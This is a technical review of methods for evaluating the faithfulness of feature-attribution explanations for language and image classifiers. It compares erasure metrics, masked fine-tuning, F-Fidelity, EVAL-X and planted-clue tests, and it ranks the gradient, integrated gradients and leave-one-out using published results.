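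The results were less reliable on the artificial stories in bAbI-2 and bAbI-3. In the worst case, three of the five runs with the larger RoBERTa model were unstable. Madsen and colleagues excluded such outliers from their average over the 16 datasets, but showed them in the results for each dataset. They expected better training settings to fix the problem, since they had used default settings not designed for artificial stories. Until someone shows that better settings work, the finding that accuracy doesn't drop applies only to runs that converge.

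Full masking is also a limited check, because a model could pass by giving the most common answer whenever it sees many masks, even if useful words remain. Nobody knows how accurate the model should be on partly masked texts, so Madsen and colleagues needed another kind of test.

### Looking for unfamiliar activations

They used Max-Simes-Fisher (MaSF), a statistical test that other researchers designed for image classifiers. It compares a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute from a text, with the activations for validation texts that contain random masks like those in training.

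For each number in a layer's output, MaSF takes its highest value across the text's tokens and ranks it among the corresponding values for the validation texts. If only 2 percent of them are lower, or only 2 percent are higher, the p-value is 0.02. RoBERTa-base has 12 layers with 768 numbers each, so one text gives 9,216 p-values. Even for an ordinary text, hundreds of these will be below 0.05 by chance.

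MaSF therefore combines the p-values, first within each layer using Simes's method. This method sorts n p-values from lowest to highest, multiplies the i-th by n/i, and takes the smallest result. For example, 0.01, 0.04, 0.30 and 0.80 become 0.04, 0.08, 0.40 and 0.80, so the combined value is 0.04. Fisher's method then combines the layers by adding the logarithms of their p-values. After each step, MaSF compares the result with the validation texts again. Madsen and colleagues used Simes's method once more to get one p-value for the whole masked test set. They repeated this for every importance measure and every masked share, because a measure's masks may differ from random ones.

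The test's null hypothesis is that the masked texts come from the same distribution as the validation texts. A p-value below 0.05 is evidence that some of the masked texts are out of distribution for the model. A higher p-value doesn't prove that they are all in distribution, because the test may fail to detect a real difference.

MaSF could miss an unusual combination of ordinary values because it first tests each value separately. It also takes the highest value in each text, which can hide an unusual value at another token. The validation texts cover all masking rates together, so a lightly masked text could pass because its activations resemble those of a heavily masked one.

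Masked test sets passed consistently only after masked fine-tuning. The difference between masked and ordinary fine-tuning was smaller on BoolQ. Madsen and colleagues suspected that its 7,542 training texts were too few for ordinary fine-tuning to erase what RoBERTa had learned about masks in pretraining.

On a few datasets, including bAbI-2, fully masked texts failed the test even after masked fine-tuning. Madsen and colleagues considered this a false alarm because the model's accuracy was fine, and noted that the validation set contains very few fully masked texts. The formula above supports the second point, since only about one in 300 masked copies of a 300-token story is fully masked. But majority-class accuracy is easy to reach, so it doesn't show whether the activations were normal.

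### Whether the training changes what the model uses

Masked fine-tuning can change the evidence a model uses for its predictions without changing its accuracy. Suppose an ordinary classifier relies on "great" in the ten-token review and ignores "liked". Learning "liked" would do little to reduce the training loss if "great" is always present. With masked fine-tuning, "great" is masked and "liked" is visible in one-sixth of the masked copies, or one-twelfth of all copies, so training now favors learning both words. An accurate explanation of the fine-tuned classifier would then be wrong about the ordinary one.

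*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) found some evidence of such changes in an image classifier. Networks fine-tuned with more masking coped better with missing pixels but agreed less often with the original network's predictions. Masked fine-tuning masks up to 100 percent of the input, but it leaves half the examples in each batch unmasked, which may limit the change.

Madsen and colleagues reply that the model they test is the one the developer deploys. If the masked fine-tuned classifier makes the decisions, it doesn't matter that another classifier would have used other words. This is a good answer for a developer who plans ahead, but it doesn't help someone with an existing model, who would have to fine-tune it again and deploy the new version. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this but note that the law increasingly requires developers to think about explanations before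 deployment. The reply also doesn't show that an importance measure works equally well on ordinary RoBERTa models.

A harder problem is that the model could learn one way to classify whole reviews and another for masked ones, because the mask token distinguishes the two. Madsen and colleagues compare their method to training a model on two tasks, and argue that language models have enough spare capacity for both. If the model did learn two ways to classify reviews, its response to masks would reveal little about how it classifies a whole review, as with Hsia and colleagues' wrapper. MaSF wouldn't detect this, because both kinds of text are familiar to the model.

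Training on lightly masked texts makes such a split less likely because a review with one mask is almost complete. This helps more with short texts than long ones, because three in 11 masked copies of a ten-token review have at most two masks, compared with three in 301 for a 300-token story.

The training may also favor certain importance measures, such as leave-one-out. Leave-one-out masks a token to measure its importance, and the test also masks tokens to check the ranking, so both rely on the responses to masks that the model learned in training. Madsen and colleagues see this as an advantage. They argue that leave-one-out is sound in principle but can give wrong results when the model can't handle masked input, so training the model to handle it makes the explanations more faithful.

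They admit that they have no ablation comparing their models with the same models after ordinary fine-tuning to support this claim. They say such a comparison would be invalid because masked texts would be out-of-distribution for the ordinary models. Instead, they point to higher scores than under Recursive ROAR, but concede that this comparison is imperfect because the models differ and Recursive ROAR leaks the label.

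Their objection rules out an ablation that uses the erasure test, but researchers could instead plant the same misleading cue in the training data for both kinds of fine-tuning, confirm that both models rely on it, and check whether leave-one-out finds it more often in the masked fine-tuned model. The result would apply only to models trained on altered data, but it would test the claim without using masking to evaluate the attributions.

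### F-Fidelity

F-Fidelity also fine-tunes a model on random masks, but it uses a copy of the original model and limits how much the test erases. By default, Zheng and colleagues mask up to 10 percent of the input when they fine-tune the copy. To test an explanation, they erase a random half of the features it marks as important, or fewer if half would exceed 10 percent of the whole input. They repeat this 50 times and record how far the copy's accuracy falls. They compute a second score the same way, using the features marked as unimportant.

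Every explanation is tested on the same copy of the model, so the explanations can't leak information into its training. The copy is still a different model from the one people want explained. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, a ResNet classifier had an accuracy of 73.23 percent and its copy 73.10 percent. A Vision Transformer, another kind of image classifier, had an accuracy of 50.25 percent and its copy 46.91 percent.

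Fine-tuning made the model much more accurate when pixels were missing. With a random 10 percent of the pixels set to zero, the original ResNet's accuracy dropped to 41.81 percent, while the fine-tuned copy's stayed at 72.97 percent.

Zheng and colleagues tested the metric by adding increasing amounts of noise to an attribution map. This produced six versions, and they assumed they knew the correct order. The table shows how well four metrics recovered this order for the ResNet when important pixels were erased. A score of −1 means a perfect match, and +1 means a fully reversed order.

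| Metric | SmoothGrad-Squared maps | Grad-CAM maps |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure on the original network | −0.68 | 0.81 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 |
| Limited random erasure on the original network | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 |

Erasing fewer pixels was enough to get the right order for SmoothGrad-Squared without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning mattered for Grad-CAM, where ROAR almost reversed the order. Zheng and colleagues attributed this to label leakage and possible problems in training the new networks.

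F-Fidelity offered little improvement on text because rerunning the original models already recovered the order almost perfectly on SST-2 and BoolQ. Zheng and colleagues recommended simpler metrics when a model is robust to missing input. They used LSTMs and small transformers, so their results don't show that larger pretrained models are equally robust. Even their own SST-2 transformer fell from 80.85 to 73.28 percent accuracy when 10 percent of the tokens were erased.

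The limit on erasure also makes redundancy hard to detect. Ten percent of the ten-token review is one token, so F-Fidelity would erase either "great" or "liked" but not both. The classifier would still classify the review as positive, and the correct explanation would get a score of zero. Masked fine-tuning lets researchers erase both words.

### EVAL-X

EVAL-X evaluates explanations with a model independent of the one being explained. *Have We Learned to Explain?* introduced it in 2021 to detect explanations that encode the answer in their choice of features. The evaluator learns to predict the true label from inputs with each feature masked with 50 percent probability. It then receives only the features an explanation selected, and a good selection should let it predict the label.

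Encoding can arise when one network selects features and another learns to classify from the selection. On MNIST, a method called L2X selected a single pixel per image, and its classifier identified 96.0 percent of the handwritten digits because the pixel's position had become a code for the digit. ROAR would miss this, since a retrained network can also learn the code. EVAL-X's evaluator, which was trained on random masks and had not learned the code, got only 11.4 percent right, barely better than guessing. REAL-X, which also trains its classifier on random masks, reached 93.8 percent accuracy with its own classifier and 86.7 percent with the evaluator.

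EVAL-X trains on fewer very heavily or very lightly masked inputs than masked fine-tuning does. With 300 tokens and a 50 percent chance of masking each one, almost every training copy keeps between 124 and 176 tokens. An explanation that keeps 30 tokens is therefore unlike anything in the evaluator's training data. With masked fine-tuning, about a tenth of the masked copies keep 30 tokens or fewer.

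The two methods also measure different things. EVAL-X estimates how well the selected features predict the true label. If a classifier calls a good review negative because it misreads the word "unpredictable", a faithful explanation should select that word. EVAL-X would give that explanation a poor score, because the word doesn't help predict the true label.

### Models that generate text

Madsen and colleagues developed masked fine-tuning for masked language models, which read the words on both sides of a gap. They left causal language models, which generate text one token at a time from left to right, for later work. For these models, they suggested either masking random input tokens while training the model to generate text, or telling an instruction-following model in its prompt that a marker stands for missing words. The second option needs no training, but researchers would still have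 to check that the model treats the marker as missing words. Madsen and colleagues noted that Vafa and colleagues had applied a similar training idea to causal models in 2021, for explanations that select a set of words instead of scoring them all.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines faithfulness in a way that requires the model to be trained to accept masked input. A comprehensiveness score from a language model without this training would not meet the definition, however closely it matched the attribution.

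Developers who can reach a model only through its outputs can't fine-tune it this way. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) instead removes whole sentences from the prompt and compares the new output with the original. Its sufficiency score is high if the model produces similar text from the selected sentences alone. Its comprehensiveness score, computed with those sentences removed, should be low, which is the reverse of ERASER's convention. A larger gap between the two scores is better.

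Removing sentences leaves more natural text than masking scattered words, but a generative model may also have learned the removed information during training. If the prompt no longer gives a famous scientist's birthplace, the model may still produce it. The output then hardly changes, even if the model relied on the prompt when the sentence was there. Training the model to accept missing text wouldn't solve this, because the information would still be stored in the model.

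## How the metrics rank gradient, integrated gradients and leave-one-out

Integrated gradients with 50 steps takes about 50 times as much computation as the gradient. Developers usually accept the extra computation because they expect more faithful scores, and Madsen and colleagues used Recursive ROAR to test whether the scores are more faithful. The table shows RACU in percent, averaged over five training runs, with 95 percent intervals. Anemia, like Diabetes, is a set of hospital records.

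| Dataset | BiLSTM: gradient | BiLSTM: integrated gradients | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.1 (−0.2 to 5.5) | 32.5 (31.5 to 33.4) | 25.4 (23.4 to 28.5) | 35.1 (33.4 to 37.5) |
| SST | 7.6 (5.6 to 9.9) | 37.8 (32.5 to 42.4) | 26.1 (23.9 to 27.7) | 32.9 (31.4 to 34.7) |
| SNLI | 18.7 (15.2 to 23.8) | −13.9 (−18.9 to −8.9) | 50.7 (49.9 to 51.8) | 56.7 (55.6 to 57.7) |
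| Anemia | 1.0 (−3.1 to 3.8) | 4.9 (3.1 to 7.6) | 18.2 (4.4 to 30.0) | 12.5 (5.5 to 23.8) |
| Diabetes | 57.4 (50.4 to 65.2) | 11.4 (−3.6 to 19.8) | 57.9 (38.1 to 72.3) | 26.1 (1.0 to 38.1) |
| bAbI-1 | 66.1 (59.6 to 72.0) | 59.1 (51.7 to 65.9) | 64.2 (61.6 to 66.8) | 48.2 (42.5 to 52.3) |
| bAbI-2 | 66.3 (61.2 to 70.5) | 34.6 (19.8 to 48.0) | 57.8 (55.8 to 59.8) | 42.0 (37.2 to 45.8) |
| bAbI-3 | 73.0 (65.4 to 82.1) | 25.9 (16.8 to 34.4) | 34.0 (18.9 to 48.6) | −27.9 (−77.0 to −9.9) |

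On RoBERTa, integrated gradients did better on SNLI and both sets of film reviews, and the gradient did better on all three bAbI sets. The gradient also had the higher average on the hospital records, but the intervals overlap for Anemia and touch for Diabetes.

On SNLI, the order is reversed for the BiLSTM. Integrated gradients led by 6 points on RoBERTa, but on the BiLSTM it was 33 points behind the gradient and worse than random masking. Madsen and colleagues concluded that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so nobody can recommend one measure in general. The table supports task dependence more strongly than model dependence, since SNLI is the only dataset where the order clearly differs between the two models. The size of the lead varies between models much more than the order does. On IMDB, integrated gradients led by 29 points on the BiLSTM and 10 on RoBERTa.

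Label leakage lowers RACU, so the negative scores call for some caution. Integrated gradients got its worst score on bAbI-3 with RoBERTa, where Madsen and colleagues saw the clearest signs of leakage. It may have scored below the gradient there partly because its masks revealed more about the answer.

Input times gradient scored below the plain gradient on all eight datasets with RoBERTa. Madsen and colleagues tested attention only on the BiLSTM, because RoBERTa has many sets of attention weights and no standard way to combine them into one score per token. On that model, attention was among the best measures on most datasets. It scored 36.5 percent on SNLI, for example.

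For most measures, performance fell most as the first 10 or 20 percent of tokens were masked. Madsen and colleagues took this to mean that the measures find the most important tokens but rank the rest poorly. It could also mean that few of the remaining tokens mattered. The study did not test leave-one-out.

### Adding leave-one-out

In 2024, Madsen and colleagues included leave-one-out in their tests of RoBERTa models with masked fine-tuning. These are the RACU scores, in percent, for two of the 16 datasets:

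| Measure | SST-2, absolute | SST-2, signed | bAbI-2, absolute | bAbI-2, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40.4 | | 96.3 | |
| Input times gradient | 23.5 | −12.2 | 92.0 | 65.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.3 | 105.6 | 98.3 | 136.3 |
| Leave-one-out | 54.9 | 171.3 | 96.3 | 136.0 |
| Beam search | | 187.3 | | 139.2 |

Beam search is grouped with the signed measures because it looks for the masking order that most weakens the model's prediction of the label, so it leaves evidence against the label unmasked.

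Among the absolute measures on SST-2, leave-one-out scored almost 10 points higher than integrated gradients, whose interval overlapped with the gradient's. On bAbI-2, all three scored within two points of each other and close to 100 percent, which left hardly any room for differences. The gradient no longer had the 16-point lead over integrated gradients that it had on this dataset under Recursive ROAR. Leakage may have lowered integrated gradients' score under Recursive ROAR, but the two tests also used different models.

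Signed scores can exceed 100 percent because masking the evidence for the correct label can push the model below its fully masked performance. On SST-2, the ideal area was about 30 points (the unnormalized area divided by RACU). Signed leave-one-out had an area of 51.6 points, so its curve averaged about 21 points below the fully masked performance.

Ranking signed and absolute measures together would therefore be misleading. On SST-2, signed integrated gradients scores almost twice as much as absolute leave-one-out, but leave-one-out scores higher when both are signed or both are absolute.

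Signed attributions don't always score better than absolute ones. On SST-2, input times gradient did worse than random masking when signed but better than random masking when absolute.

Madsen and colleagues concluded that attribution methods that mask tokens, such as leave-one-out and beam search, are consistently the most faithful. On bAbI-2, though, signed integrated gradients did as well as signed leave-one-out.

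### Why leave-one-out starts ahead

Part of leave-one-out's advantage follows from its definition. Suppose it uses the same replacement value, the same class and the same probability as comprehensiveness. Then the score of token t is

$$s_t = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus \{t\})_j = \text{comprehensiveness}(\{t\})$$

The token with the highest leave-one-out score is the single token with the highest comprehensiveness, so when the test erases one token, no other measure can get a higher comprehensiveness score than leave-one-out, however well that measure describes the model.

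The guarantee fails if leave-one-out deletes words while the metric masks them, or if the scores explain the true label while the metric uses the predicted one. It also fails for absolute leave-one-out, which may rank a word like "bonehead" first. It doesn't extend to sufficiency, because leave-one-out never runs the model on a token by itself.

Zhou and Shah proved a similar result for two other metrics. The first is whether removing the top token changes the predicted class. The second is the rank correlation between the importance scores and the effect of removing each token separately. Leave-one-out always gets a correlation of 1.0 because its importance scores are those same effects. In their tests on RoBERTa, LIME got 0.53, integrated gradients 0.37 and the gradient 0.16.

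The result about the predicted class seems to hold only when there are two classes. Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. Removing one word changes these to 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and removing another changes them to 0.46, 0.50 and 0.04. Leave-one-out ranks the first word higher because removing it lowers the predicted class's probability by 0.10, compared with 0.04 for the second, but only removing the second word changes the prediction.

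Redundancy can break the guarantee as soon as the test erases two tokens. In the running example, "great" scores 0.05 and "liked" scores 0.04. Suppose another token scores 0.045 and its effect adds to that of "great". Leave-one-out ranks "great" and that token highest, so the test erases them and comprehensiveness is 0.095. Erasing "great" and "liked" instead would give at least 0.45.

Recomputing the scores after erasing "great" solves this, but recomputing doesn't work for every sentence. Zhou and Shah give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful." If any one of the three adjectives is enough for the classifier, removing one or two of them has no effect. All three therefore start with a score of zero, and recomputing would give the last one a nonzero score only after the other two had been erased for some other reason.

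For a 20-token sentence, the 2024 tests recomputed the scores each time two more tokens were removed. On SST-2, leave-one-out therefore came close to choosing, at each step, the token whose removal would hurt the model's prediction most. This advantage was smaller on longer texts.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency for all three measures

Zhou and Shah scored all three measures on their RoBERTa sentiment model:

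| Measure | Comprehensiveness ↑ | Sufficiency ↓ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

Integrated gradients scored slightly better than leave-one-out on comprehensiveness over the whole curve, even though leave-one-out is guaranteed to score best when only one token is removed. Leave-one-out scored slightly better on sufficiency, where it has no such guarantee.

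The gradient was far behind on both, perhaps partly because it has no sign. When Madsen and colleagues compared absolute measures on similar sentences, the gradient was only 5 points behind integrated gradients.

Zaman and Belinkov obtained much closer results on XNLI, a multilingual set of sentence pairs. They used the English texts, averaged over several versions of multilingual BERT and XLM-R, and varied two details that papers often leave out. They calculated scores to explain either the probability of the predicted class or the loss, which measures the error on the true label. They also combined the numbers for each word's vector by taking either the mean, which keeps the sign, or the L2 norm, which doesn't.

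| Measure | Comp. ↑, predicted class | Comp. ↑, loss | Suff. ↓, predicted class | Suff. ↓, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.316 | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.264 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 norm | 0.310 | 0.316 | 0.267 | 0.280 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.304 | 0.293 | 0.286 | 0.231 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.290 | 0.308 | 0.289 | 0.266 |

The gradient has the highest comprehensiveness when the scores explain the predicted class, and integrated gradients has the highest when they explain the loss. For scores that explain the loss, integrated gradients ranks last in sufficiency with the L2 norm and first with the mean. Different choices of these settings could produce almost any ranking of the methods.

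The scores of the methods Zaman and Belinkov tested had a standard deviation of only 0.01 for comprehensiveness and 0.02 for sufficiency. They argued that the models' reactions to damaged text hid the real differences between methods. They also proposed a test without damaged text, which compares the attribution scores of matching words in translations of the same sentence. A faithful method should give those words similar scores. The correlation was 0.61 for integrated gradients and 0.57 for the gradient, both with the L2 norm, but only 0.15 for leave-one-out. Because methods that alter the input did relatively better on the erasure metrics, Zaman and Belinkov concluded that erasure unfairly favors them.

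The translation test has its own bias, because a method can score well by being consistent without being faithful. One method only reads the activations in a layer, so it gives the same scores whichever output it is supposed to explain. With the L2 norm, it still had the second-best correlation, 0.70. The way the numbers were combined also mattered more than the choice between the gradient and integrated gradients. The correlation for integrated gradients fell from 0.61 to 0.19 with the mean.

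The choice of model can affect one attribution method's scores more than others'. In Zhao and Aletras' 2024 comparison, integrated gradients was the only method whose comprehensiveness and sufficiency differed significantly between monolingual and multilingual models in both the BERT and RoBERTa families. The comparison didn't include leave-one-out.

### Searching for the best-scoring explanation

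Zhou and Shah asked why researchers design importance measures on other grounds and then score them on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If these metrics really measure the quality of an explanation, researchers could search directly for the explanation that scores best. Zhou and Shah's beam search does this by maximizing comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. On the RoBERTa sentiment model, it reached 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, 0.481 for integrated gradients, 0.469 for leave-one-out and 0.218 for the gradient.

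Even with a beam of one, where the search adds whichever word looks best at each step, it still reached 0.697. This took 0.38 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.75 for LIME. A beam of one is similar to recomputing leave-one-out after every word, so most of leave-one-out's shortfall probably comes from keeping the same ranking throughout.

Hase and colleagues had also searched for high-scoring explanations, but chose a separate set of tokens for each length, so the best pair of tokens might leave out the best single token. Zhou and Shah's method produces one ranking for all lengths, which is easier to show to a user but may score lower at any given length.

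One objection is that the method is circular. It searches for the highest score, so doing well on that score isn't evidence that the explanation is faithful. Zhou and Shah acknowledged that, more generally, any importance measure ranks first on a metric defined as closeness to its own scores. Ranking first is therefore meaningful only if there are independent reasons to trust the metric.

They tried to answer the objection by looking for signs that the search had overfitted. On another metric, the share of words that must be removed before the predicted class changes, the search still did best:

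| Measure | Words removed before the prediction changes ↓ |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 25.2% |
| LIME | 28.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 39.6% |
| Leave-one-out | 40.6% |
| Gradient | 54.5% |

They also added random noise to the rankings so that many words swapped places. The search's scores fell slightly faster than those of other methods on some metrics but remained competitive, whereas they should have dropped sharply if the rankings had relied on a few unusual combinations of words.

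These checks are not fully independent, because they all measure how the same model's output changes when words are removed from a sentence. Zhou and Shah deleted words without training the model on such incomplete sentences, and treated the out-of-distribution problem as a separate question. If the search exploits the model's response to incomplete sentences to improve its score on one metric, its scores on the others could therefore improve too.

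Madsen and colleagues ran beam search on models trained on masked inputs. It beat signed leave-one-out by 16 points on SST-2 but by only 3 on bAbI-2, where the intervals overlap. A beam of limited width may miss the best order, and leave-one-out occasionally did better.

The search makes sense when people want to know which words would change the output most if removed. Comprehensiveness is the right target for that question, so there is no reason to accept a lower score from integrated gradients. Deciding whether those words also explain how the model handled the full text requires evidence other than the score the search optimized.

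### Planted clues

A planted clue provides such evidence because the researcher knows where it is, and the importance measure is not given its location. Zhou and Shah gave film-review sentences random labels, then added clues that revealed the new labels. A model trained on this data had to use the clues to predict the labels accurately.

The clues were either a word such as "terrible" or a whole sentence, inserted at the beginning or end of the text. In another version, the clues replaced common words throughout, so that "a", "an" and "the" all became "a" for one label and "the" for the other. The table shows the share of clue words that each measure ranked in the top k, where k is the number of clue words. "One class" means only texts with one of the labels were changed.

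| Clue | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Leave-one-out | LIME | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word, both classes | 0.91 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Inserted word, one class | 0.51 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Inserted sentence, both classes | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Inserted sentence, one class | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Replaced words, both classes | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
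| Replaced words, one class | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Leave-one-out beat the gradient and integrated gradients on every inserted clue but lost to both on replaced words. Redundancy among the replaced words could explain the loss. Zhou and Shah replaced 27 percent of the words on average, or about five in a 19-word sentence. If each carries the same clue, removing one leaves the model with four others.

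The gradient beat integrated gradients in five of the six settings, even though its comprehensiveness on ordinary reviews was much lower. Beam search did better than LIME in one setting and worse in two, so its higher comprehensiveness didn't make it better at finding known clues. Zhou and Shah suggested that the erasure metrics and some of these clues call for different explanations. For example, replacing "a" with "the" would point the model to the other label, but deleting "a" only removes the word.

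In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) had developed a protocol of this kind for BERT and LSTM models. They planted shortcuts in several text datasets and tested four classes of importance measure. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had considered too simplistic worked very well on BERT.

Madsen and colleagues considered this the most valid alternative to their own approach, but cautioned that a model may behave very differently on texts with a planted shortcut.

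### Testing the metrics themselves

Two metrics can rank the same explanations very differently. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example from a convolutional network that classifies film reviews. For one sentence, sufficiency ranked leave-one-out first, followed by integrated gradients, the gradient and LIME. When the explanations were ranked by the share of words that must be removed to change the prediction, LIME came first and leave-one-out last, with integrated gradients still second and the gradient third.

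To decide which metrics to trust, Chan and colleagues introduced diagnosticity, which Zhao and Aletras later used to test their soft metrics. Its formal definition is the probability that a metric prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here u ≻ v means explanation u is more faithful than v, and u ≻_F v means metric F scores u as more faithful. Chan and colleagues paired explanations from real methods (LIME, leave-one-out, and two versions each of the gradient and integrated gradients) with random scores. They assumed the real explanation was very likely to be more faithful. They generated 8,000 pairs for each combination of model and dataset. The table shows how often each metric scored the real explanation as more faithful, averaged over three datasets.

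| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Correlation as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation as words are removed | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Share of words removed before the prediction changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether removing the top word changes the prediction | 8.1% | 10.5% |

Chan and colleagues recommended comprehensiveness and sufficiency. These metrics need at most five runs of the model per text, while the correlation metrics need one run per token, or an average of 193 runs per text on IMDB.

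The result of 8.1 percent is low mainly because of ties, not because the metric usually preferred random scores. Removing one word rarely changes the prediction, so the real and random explanations usually both get a score of zero, and a tie doesn't count as a preference for the real one.

The bigger problem is the assumption that real explanations are more faithful than random ones. On SNLI, integrated gradients did worse than random masking on Madsen and colleagues' BiLSTM, though leakage may have contributed. If one in five real explanations were less faithful than the random explanation paired with it, even a perfect metric would score the real one higher in only 80 percent of pairs. A score of 76.7 could therefore reflect errors in the metric, unfaithful explanations, or both. A metric could also score well by favoring a trait that real methods share, such as highlighting content words.

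In 2023, Zhao and Aletras reported an average of 0.394 for normalized comprehensiveness, far below Chan and colleagues' result for ordinary comprehensiveness. Normalization may explain part of the gap, because it treats any rise in probability as zero and so creates more ties. The choice of data also matters, since Zhao and Aletras' results varied more between tasks than between attribution methods. To their surprise, the metrics also ranked those methods differently.

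High diagnosticity is only weak evidence that a metric can rank methods such as gradient and integrated gradients, because distinguishing a real method from random scores is much easier than deciding which of two reasonable methods is better. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity to explanations written in ordinary language. It uses edited models to create pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations, so it doesn't need to assume that random scores are less faithful.

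### Why agreement between measures proves little

Another approach is to compare importance measures with each other. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) computed rank correlations between attention weights and two other measures, the gradient and leave-one-out. It found no consistent correlation with either, according to the summary in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison in a broader setting and also found little correlation. Both papers took this as evidence against attention as an explanation.

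Low correlation shows that the measures disagree, but not which one is wrong, and high correlation could come from a shared error. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that the gradient and leave-one-out are insufficient to interpret a neural network, though they argued that both at least have a known meaning. Madsen and colleagues went further, saying that neither a correlation nor the lack of one is evidence about faithfulness.

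Two measures can also disagree because they measure different things. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed the gradient, so their gradient left out any effect a word had by changing those weights. Leave-one-out includes that effect.

A rank correlation also gives a lot of weight to unimportant words. Suppose two measures both rank "great" first and "liked" second in the ten-token review, but order the other eight tokens at random. Of the 45 pairs of tokens, 17 include "great" or "liked", and both measures order these the same way. They order about half of the other 28 pairs the same way, so the expected Kendall correlation is only 17/45, or 0.38, even though both measures rank the important words identically.

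Recursive ROAR gives a different result for attention. Madsen and colleagues used the same BiLSTM design and datasets as Jain and Wallace, and attention scored higher than the gradient on all eight datasets, though often by less than the margin of error. Jain and Wallace had found in 2019 that attention did not match several other measures, including the gradient, but that mismatch may reflect weaknesses in the gradient as much as in attention.

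### The orders found

In the table below, rank 1 is the best measure tested. Measures share a rank if their 95 percent intervals overlap or touch. Where a study gives no intervals, the ranks follow the raw scores. The XNLI rows use the L2 norm for the gradient and integrated gradients. The ROAR row uses Hooker and colleagues' image results with 90 percent of the pixels erased, where both measures did worse than random. Cells are empty where a study didn't test a measure or the variant doesn't exist.

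| Metric | Model | Data | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | ResNet-50 | ImageNet, Food 101, Birdsnap | 1 | 2 | |
| Recursive ROAR | BiLSTM | IMDB, SST | 2 | 1 | |
| Recursive ROAR | BiLSTM | SNLI, Diabetes, bAbI-2, bAbI-3 | 1 | 2 | |
| Recursive ROAR | BiLSTM | Anemia, bAbI-1 | 1= | 1= | |
| Recursive ROAR | RoBERTa | IMDB, SST, SNLI | 2 | 1 | |
| Recursive ROAR | RoBERTa | bAbI-1, bAbI-2, bAbI-3 | 1 | 2 | |
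| Recursive ROAR | RoBERTa | Anemia, Diabetes | 1= | 1= | |
| RACU without retraining, absolute | RoBERTa, masked fine-tuning | SST-2 | 2= | 2= | 1 |
| RACU without retraining, absolute | RoBERTa, masked fine-tuning | bAbI-2 | 1= | 1= | 1= |
| RACU without retraining, signed | RoBERTa, masked fine-tuning | SST-2 | | 2 | 1 |
| RACU without retraining, signed | RoBERTa, masked fine-tuning | bAbI-2 | | 1= | 1= |
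| Comprehensiveness | RoBERTa | SST | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Sufficiency | RoBERTa | SST | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Comprehensiveness, predicted class | Multilingual BERT, XLM-R | XNLI | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Comprehensiveness, loss | Multilingual BERT, XLM-R | XNLI | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Sufficiency, predicted class | Multilingual BERT, XLM-R | XNLI | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sufficiency, loss | Multilingual BERT, XLM-R | XNLI | 1 | 3 | 2 |
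| Planted word, both classes | Retrained sentiment classifier | Altered SST | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Planted replacements, both classes | Retrained sentiment classifier | Altered SST | 1 | 2 | 3 |
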